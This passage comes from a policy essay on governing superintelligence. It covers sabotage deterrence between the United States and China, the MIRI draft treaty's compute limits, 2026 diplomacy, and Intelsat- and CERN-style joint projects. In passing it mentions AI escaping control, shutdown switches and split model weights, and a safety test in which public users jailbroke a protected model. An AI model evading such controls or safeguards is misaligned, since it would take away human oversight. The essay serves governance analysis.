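Governments could lengthen the warning time. Barnett and Scher suggest that they let each other monitor AI projects, or that they dismantle data centres and chip plants, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But MIRI points out that using sabotage threats to obtain inspections is circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to punish it, and the inspections were supposed to supply that knowledge. Spying could supply some of it at first, though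 probably with the errors that Arnold describes.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers watch their training runs closely, and if they find tampering, they can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* reports that in the tabletop exercises its author had taken part in, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly.

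*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a related problem. A state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if it ignored the threat and its rival attacked, so it might as well try for a monopoly.

A little arithmetic connects the two objections. Let *G* be the value a state places on success, *p* its chance of succeeding despite sabotage, and *C* the extra cost of trying and failing compared with holding back. A state that weighs only these things will try if

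*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

MIRI argues that sabotage leaves *p* well above zero, and Rehman and colleagues argue that *C* is small. When *G* is permanent security or world dominance, the left side easily exceeds the right. A rival can raise *C* by threatening targets beyond the AI programme, but that makes a wider war more likely.

Sabotage that only delays a rival can prevent a monopoly, because a monopoly requires a lead as well as a powerful system. If sabotage delayed American developers by six months while Chinese developers kept working, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. But if the United States retaliated and delayed China by six months too, the lead would return to seven months. Losing the same amount of hardware would also hurt China more, since it has much less compute.

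Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would help even against a state that refused to give up its bid for dominance. That state would have to spend money on defences, might choose less provocative research methods, and would reveal its intentions by carrying on. These are real gains, but they would slow and expose the bid rather than deter it.

### Whether either side would dare

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole prediction.

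A reader who commented on Delaney's review thought it about 95% likely that China would try the milder kinds of sabotage, but only about 20% likely that it would go as far as direct strikes. These are personal judgements, but there are reasons to doubt strikes more than sabotage. States already hack each other routinely, so low-level sabotage needs no great change of policy, whereas a missile strike on a civilian data centre in a nuclear-armed country would break with decades of restraint. China might also decide that it can keep up by copying or stealing American models, and so has no need to take the risk.

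Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what is at stake. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear norms changed after everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and a government trying to stop superintelligence would have to act before any such demonstration.

### Better security and the missing rungs

The milder responses work only while AI projects are vulnerable to them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if developers made their projects resistant to sabotage, ballistic attacks would be the only threat left. Delaney notes that China seems unable to fire a long-range missile at the United States that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A strike meant for a data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

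Barnett and Scher write that MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models, but not so secure that rival states can't see inside and interfere. The range of security that meets both conditions may be narrowing, because AI makes skilled hacking easier and so gives small groups some of the abilities that once belonged to states.

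Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to build security that could withstand a superpower, partly because doing so would hurt competitiveness. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival would have time to respond while a state fortified its projects, and could treat the fortification as evidence of hostile intent. But a government might fortify its data centres simply because another government has threatened to attack them. The more seriously each side takes the threat of sabotage, the more reason it has to remove the vulnerability that deterrence depends on.

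Some researchers at RAND want to remove the threat of attack on AI projects, which this kind of deterrence depends on. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI projects more resilient.

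The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven advances, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. In that case, a rival could safely let a well-defended project continue. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a recursion could produce a sudden leap, a project that nobody can disrupt would force the trailing country to choose between war and submission.

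### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. MAD depended on weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. Because each side could always retaliate, neither gained anything by striking first.

Under MAIM, the attack comes before the rival finishes its project. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of MAD, because it rewards the side that acts early on uncertain evidence. He and his RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the nuclear parallel holds, partly because a victim of sabotage may not know who did it.

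Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction. They say it relies on pre-emption, so it needs neither a reliable way to retaliate nor a known attacker, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Barnett and Scher also cite Iran as a precedent, along with Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are discouraging precedents for deterrence. North Korea built its bomb anyway, and none of the targets could threaten its attackers with nuclear destruction at the time, as the United States and China can threaten each other.

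Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM better when they argue that any race to superintelligence would create the dangers critics blame on it. A frightened government may consider sabotage even if no one has written a doctrine for it. Clear warnings and remote data centres would make such a crisis less deadly, and a government could adopt both without endorsing the rest of the plan.

### Countries that cannot deter anyone

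A working balance between rivals would benefit weaker countries, since no single power could dictate to all of them. If the United States cut off Brazil's supply of chips, for example, Brazil might be able to turn to China. It would lose this option if the two powers agreed to restrict sales together, and keeping AI from terrorists could give them a reason to do so.

MAIM would do much less to protect weaker countries from domination by either superpower. China would threaten sabotage to protect itself from an American monopoly, but it would have little reason to risk war to stop Washington from using AI to bully a small neighbour. Weaker countries would also have no say in setting the red lines.

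Some countries would be in more danger than before. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Countries that build no frontier AI could still become targets if they host the hardware or help to make it. Barnett and Scher include chip supply chains among the possible targets, which would put Taiwan and the Netherlands at risk. The American chips bound for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could make data centres there targets in a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

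## The view that the United States and China should agree to limit AI

Both powers keep racing under threats of sabotage until one of them gives way or attacks. Supporters of an agreement think the two governments could instead stop the race by each promising not to build superintelligence as long as the other does not build it either. They argue from the two dangers that motivate MAIM, that whoever builds superintelligence will use it against rivals or lose control of it. A government gains nothing by finishing first if it expects to lose control, and it has to fear that its rival will win if it expects the winner to stay in control.

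Neither country can end the AI race alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody restrained other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes that the United States and China agree first, then bring other countries into the agreement or restrain them.

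Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed proposal of its kind, a draft treaty, in November 2025. They mainly fear that a superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended and that people could not correct it. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that doubts this danger could still sign because it fears a rival's monopoly on AI or mass unemployment.

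Scher and colleagues admit that an agreement would require the United States to give up its technological lead, and that neither government is worried enough to sign one. Amodei, who wants to use that lead to gain time, says that halting AI development is infeasible. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour slower progress but doubted that countries could agree on it.

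### Who would run the agreement

Under the draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, and it can act only when both consent. It sets the budget, approves inspections of suspicious sites and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, review training runs and decide which research is too dangerous.

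The head of the technical body can tighten or loosen a technical limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either power can veto it.

Other countries can join the agreement without joining the council. The council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. Scher and colleagues expect that states with enough power, or enough leverage over AI development, may negotiate seats on the council later. They propose starting with two members because AI changes fast, and rules that need fewer signatures can be changed faster.

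### Limits on training and chips

The draft sets its limits by the total computation that goes into training a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must report it in advance and get approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

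These limits are low. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the 10²⁴ limit allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they leave a wide margin.

To get approval, a developer hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

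The draft also requires supervision of chips so that nobody can train a large model in secret. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Countries have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Companies keep ownership of their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

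The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The time they need to reach 10²² FLOP is

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as long, about two years. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model large enough to need approval, but training a banned one would be impractical. It is harder to determine whether inspectors could find hidden clusters and whether a government would gain by hiding them.

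### Banned research and permitted AI

A cap on computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP while staying within the 10²⁴ limit after

log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

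A single discovery could shorten this. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on spreading a training run over many small sites. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

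Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that a government could misuse the power to track scientists. Their closest precedent is a 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Much AI research also has ordinary commercial uses, so deciding what to restrict would be harder than it was for bomb designs.

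Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, would remain legal, and the technical body could let developers of these systems exceed the training limits. The draft would freeze the general ability of AI while preserving much of its current economic value.

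That division made more sense in 2025 than it does now. Scher and colleagues judged then that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so their proposal let people keep running them. They warned that once models could automate much of AI development, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training. According to Amodei, AI systems had begun to do much of that work by September 2026. Inspectors would now need to know what a model was working on as well as how many chips it was using, which would intrude far more on companies and their customers.

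### Countries that stay out or leave

Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to a country that did not join. They would also need permission to sell it many ordinary chips, since the draft covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The country's companies could still rent monitored computing power from members, although Scher and colleagues say members could cut this off too.

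Members could easily buy AI chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines. Chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, whereas a country that built a chip factory and then quit the agreement could supply itself for much longer.

The draft also allows a member to use force if there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence. The member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. It must say publicly what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

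This keeps the threat behind MAIM but ties it to a written red line, so members would be less uncertain about what would provoke an attack. However, a country that never joined could still be bombed for crossing a line it did not help set.

A member can leave the agreement, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or surrender them to a custodian that the council approves. After leaving, it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms would bind a country like Brazil, but it is hard to see who would enforce them against the United States or China, which would each have a veto on the council.

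### How a limit would end

Governments that halt development of a technology as profitable as AI will want to know when they can resume. Scher and colleagues set no end date and think the halt could last for decades. They suggest lifting it after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and experts agree that the methods work. They also want strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI from then on. They leave the details open.

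Finke studied this gap by looking at how comparable treaties end, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the ozone layer. None of them specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a country can leave while the goal is still unmet, and several countries have done so. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many governments still consider its withdrawal invalid.

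Finke proposes raising a compute limit in steps and calls the trigger for each step a *relaxation condition*. A good condition would track the danger, and all sides could tell when it had been met. It would also leave governments some control over their own affairs and, ideally, have worked in an earlier treaty. Few conditions meet all these criteria well. A fixed date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to advance rapidly once the limit rises. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

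Safety tests can mislead too. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none of them succeeded on all ten target questions. When the test was opened to the public, several people did within five days.

Finke recommends imposing the limit immediately and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose them. If the signatories still could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. He worries that with a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement could overtake those inside it.

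Under this plan, the limit ends unless the governments agree, so one that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposal until time ran out. The MIRI draft has the opposite fault, since either the United States or China could refuse to relax the limit long after the danger had passed.

The choice also affects who would be ahead when training resumed. While the cap lasted, both countries could train models of the same size, however many chips they owned. Once it ended, the number of chips would matter again. Running at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus would need almost five months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, while those at Colossus 2 would need about ten days.

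China would therefore prefer the limit to last until Huawei had caught up, and the United States would prefer it to end sooner. Under the MIRI draft, the council could cap the yearly production of AI chips, which would stop either side from building a large new stockpile. But an equal cap on production would preserve the American advantage. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, the two governments would have to bargain over hardware as well as training.

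### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In 2026 the two governments began to talk about AI regularly, but they have not agreed to limit how powerful a model either country may train.

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the wider relationship. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the official accounts and finds that both governments claimed to have achieved stability but meant different things by it. Washington emphasised deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for relations between the two countries.

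According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI talks. The analysis described this as practical, because they already met often, and predicted that the talks would focus more on export controls. The talks would then cover China's main complaint, but trade officials may not be the best people to discuss how an AI system could escape control.

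At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

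Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne. In the same interview he described the understanding more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes. A general who ordered an operation and then let AI choose every target would satisfy the narrow version but not the broad one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which concerned only AI's control over nuclear weapons.

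Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present to their treaty, and these steps resemble its beginning. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, and their governments would then set up secure lines of communication. Next, each government would tell the other before a very large training run and report confidentially each year on its data centres and most consequential AI systems. They would negotiate limits only after that. Advance notice of training runs would be a much better sign of serious intent than another summit statement, because each side would have to reveal something it now keeps secret.

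Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there, but mentions no further agreement on AI.

### Chinese official thinking

China's official statements about the talks are broad. In May 2026, according to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. A government could say this sincerely and still refuse any cap on training.

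Finke notes that some leading figures in Chinese AI and their American counterparts signed a 2023 statement by Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures make it harder to argue that China would refuse a limit because nobody there believes in the danger, though they do not bind Beijing.

Distrust of American motives may be a bigger obstacle. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Someone who sees the talks this way will probably suspect that any limit is meant to stop China from catching up. American officials have the opposite suspicion, and they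 tightened the chip controls again in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

### Whether two powers would rule everyone else

The partnerships also show why a two-member council would be awkward for China, which presents itself as a friend of countries that would have no vote on it.

Under the MIRI draft, an Indian laboratory that wanted to train a model for Indian languages with 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 80 H100s, would have to show its code and data to foreign inspectors. Either the American or the Chinese inspector could stop the training. The Dutch government could not let ASML sell a chipmaking machine to Japan unless the United States and China both agreed. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections without formally joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

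In Pettit's terms, the two powers would dominate these countries, which would have little protection if the two changed the rules. An amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China approve it. Other members may suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the council can ignore them. The council must also approve any special inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block an inspection at home. The technical body has to give both powers everything it learns, but other members have no right to that information.

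Scher and colleagues offer a serious answer when they respond to a slightly different objection, that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The draft would prevent that. It would also bind the United States and China themselves, so neither could build the overwhelming AI that others fear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

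Some countries might even find it easier to buy chips. Brazil now needs an American licence for advanced ones, whereas members of the agreement could normally expect approval. But the two powers would control the supply together, so Brazil could no longer use their rivalry to get better terms, and they could agree to tighten the terms at any time. The draft would replace the danger of domination through superior AI with a lesser but more likely harm, dependence on two governments.

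Some of that dependence is avoidable. Other members could vote on amendments, and an independent panel could review a refusal to approve a training run or the sale of a machine. Neither change would require the two powers to reveal more secrets or let anyone train a larger model. Finke imagines an agreement among China and all the NATO countries in which the signatories would decide unanimously how to relax the limit, though a smaller group could decide if unanimity proved too difficult. Every extra veto makes it harder to respond to a sudden advance, and proposals to give every country a say through the United Nations face the same problem on a larger scale.

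An expiry date could also help if the smaller members had a vote on renewal. The two powers would then need their support every few years and would have a reason to treat them well in between.

Recent diplomacy gives those countries little reason to expect such an offer. The G20 summit would be an obvious place to consult Brazil, India and Indonesia, which are all members. But in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that his sources said Washington had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda and saw the event as a setting for Trump to meet Xi.

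## The view that several countries should build the most advanced AI together

Supporters of a joint project want several governments to own superintelligence together so that none can use it against the others. If the United States and China agreed to stop, nobody would have superintelligence while the agreement lasted, but these supporters expect somebody to build it anyway. Members would pool money, chips and researchers in one organisation and stop training frontier models anywhere else. Without a close rival, the organisation could slow down whenever test results were alarming, although its monopoly would create other dangers.

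Most people who propose this have an earlier institution in mind, usually CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefer Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that Intelsat is the closer parallel because satellites, like AGI, were mainly a commercial technology that also mattered strategically.

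### How Intelsat shared satellites

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States was far enough ahead to build one alone, and its allies had not pressed it to share. But President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in poorer countries. The telephone company AT&T was also planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries.

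Within a month of the law, the US government decided to keep the United Nations and poorer countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April, and its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

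Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits, free access to the technical information and the right to compete for contracts. Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

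The United States still needed allies for 14 kinds of important decision. Each required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

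The interim agreements also committed the United States to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position at first in the hope of a better one. The Americans got a quick start and control over the early technical choices. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and took management away from COMSAT. Later, regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables drew customers away, and the end of the Cold War removed Washington's political reason for supporting Intelsat. Its members privatised it in 2001.

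Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a strategic technology it could have kept, but weaker evidence about AGI. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, so sharing the civilian ones gave away little military advantage, whereas the same AI model might both run a call centre and plan a cyberattack. The promise to renegotiate also depended on the American lead fading. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the lead could grow, leaving the allies with less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade away its later influence.

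### The plan for an Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turned the history into a detailed proposal with a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill does not include Taiwan as a founder, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

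The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt, so that it had enough of a lead to pause when necessary. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, and would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

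That threshold is 1,000 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Companies could therefore keep training models as large as today's, and better methods would let them train more capable models within the limit each year. The project could change the threshold, but if it acted slowly, it might have to compete with its members' companies.

The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, each investing in proportion to its share. Another 10% would go to countries *in good standing*, MacAskill's term for those that stay outside the project but follow the rules. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

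Like the first Intelsat agreements, these terms would be temporary. The members would have to negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Who could pass or block a decision

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which company to hire, when to release a model, what limits to put on the model's values and loyalties, and whether a country is in good standing.

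How far this restrains the United States depends on whose shares carry votes, which the plan leaves unclear. Votes are proportional to equity, but shares held by companies and individuals carry none. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that countries in good standing that are not members would have no vote either.

Suppose first that all equity carries voting rights. The nine founders would hold 52 + 15 = 67% of the votes, just above the 66.7% needed for a major decision. They could pass one without other countries' votes only if they were almost unanimous, since losing a founder with more than a third of a percentage point would block it. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares and five of them sided with the United States, those six countries would hold 61.4% and need another 5.3 points from other countries.

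Now suppose that only the founders' equity votes. The American share becomes

52 ÷ 67 ≈ 77.6%,

which clears two-thirds without anyone else. The other eight could not outvote the United States even if they all opposed it, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it.

| | All equity votes | Only founders' equity votes |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the vote | 52% | 77.6% |
| Can the US pass an ordinary decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
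| Extra votes the US needs for a major decision | 14.7 points | None |
| Other founders whose agreement it needs | Five | Five |
| Can the US block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest group of other founders that can block one | Four | Four |

Reality would probably fall between these cases. The United States has two-thirds of the vote on its own as long as voting equity totals no more than 78 points (52 ÷ ⅔). The founders account for 67, so the two-thirds rule would not constrain the United States until other countries held more than 11 voting points. That might take years, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and companies could buy much of it.

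The founder rule is therefore the real check, and it gives small countries a lot of influence. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2%. A board seat requires more than 1%, so New Zealand would not get one, but under this rule its agreement would count as much as Germany's.

MacAskill's draft treaty, however, omits the founder rule and requires only the two-thirds vote for major decisions, which include amending the treaty. If the members adopted that text and only founders' equity carried votes, the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. The omission may be an oversight, and MacAskill says he is sure that many of his specifics are wrong. Intelsat's rule was more robust because it required a fixed amount of support beyond the American votes, so the United States could never meet it alone.

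### Shared off-switches and divided weights

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. A government that controls the data centres can ignore a vote, so he adds physical and technical protections. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

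The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique. The project would hide the decryption key in a curve that takes six points to determine, and give each founder one point. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five could learn nothing about it, because an enormous number of such curves pass through any five points.

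This protects a model in storage better than one in use. To run the model, the founders must unlock its weights on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them. A model that serves customers all day would stay unlocked, and half of the hardware would be in the United States. Secure chips could reduce the danger, but the founders would have to trust whoever designed and installed them.

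If any single leader could use the switches, each of the nine governments could halt the world's most important AI project during an unrelated dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a version that requires several countries to act together. Each country regularly sends the data centres a coded message, and the centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

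In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, MacAskill writes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the switches. He suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. If the United States seized the project, the other founders could still destroy their chips, but it would keep its own and, if it had a copy of the weights, a working AGI.

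### Countries outside the founding group

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan contain about 9% of the world's people. He concedes that the plan under-represents most of humanity, but argues that it may be the best arrangement the United States would accept.

A country would be in good standing if it could show that it had not trained models above the threshold without permission and had not attacked members, by hacking or otherwise. It could then buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in products made with AI. Members would also promise to give it a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable, and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

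Countries in good standing would divide half of their 10% of the equity equally and the other half by population. If every member of the United Nations outside the founding group qualified, Brazil would get about 0.17%. On profits of $1 trillion a year, Brazil would receive $1.7 billion, or about $8 for each Brazilian. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 for each American. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the United States would have paid for its shares and Brazil would not. But if AI had replaced much of Brazilians' paid work, $8 a year would make up for little of their lost wages.

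Brazil would also depend on the founders' goodwill. They would decide whether it was in good standing, and if they decided it was not, it could lose its income and its access to AI at the same time. The plan does not include a court or an independent panel that could hear appeals.

China is a bigger problem, because the project has a monopoly only if China stops competing. MacAskill would invite China to join by buying shares, but the majority would be American. That is close to the permanent second place that Salib expects China to refuse. China could instead keep building its own AI, accept the loss of trade and treat the project as a Western bid for dominance. The Soviet Union similarly stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik. Intersputnik remained small, but the Soviet Union needed an international satellite system less than China needs advanced AI.

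### A laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for any one university or small European country. Its member states share the cost of the machines, and their scientists use them together. Frontier AI has also become too expensive for academic budgets, so people often propose a "CERN for AI" that would give researchers from many countries shared compute.

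In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains why the CERN model suits frontier AI poorly. Even rival states can cooperate at CERN because it does basic science with little military use, whereas AI models have obvious military uses and are worth stealing. An open laboratory with staff from dozens of countries would struggle to keep its model weights secret. CERN has also never had to outpace a commercial competitor.

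A joint laboratory could avoid these problems by working on AI safety or on models for science and public services. But this would leave the most powerful systems to the companies that build them now, so it would do little to stop a state from using those systems to dominate others. The laboratory could still give its members skills, and a fallback if a foreign supplier cut them off.

Europe has just started a project of roughly this kind. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) on 2 December 2026 to advance "sovereign" European research. Seven countries are taking part. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*,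 it will start with over €1 billion in total, work on frontier models and begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.

The private money comes to about €160 million a year. Microsoft spent more than 400 times that in 2025. EFAI may do valuable research on that budget, especially if governments give it generous computing time, but it won't train the world's most capable general-purpose models by matching American companies' spending.

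Europe's plans for hardware are larger. The European Union is offering €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes private investors will add €20 billion (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). With 700,000 H100 chips, the seven sites together would have about 60% of the current capacity of Colossus 2, a single American site. With Blackwell chips, which score a little over twice as high as the H100, they would have about 1.4 times its capacity. Many customers would share that capacity.

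### An American-led partnership of allies

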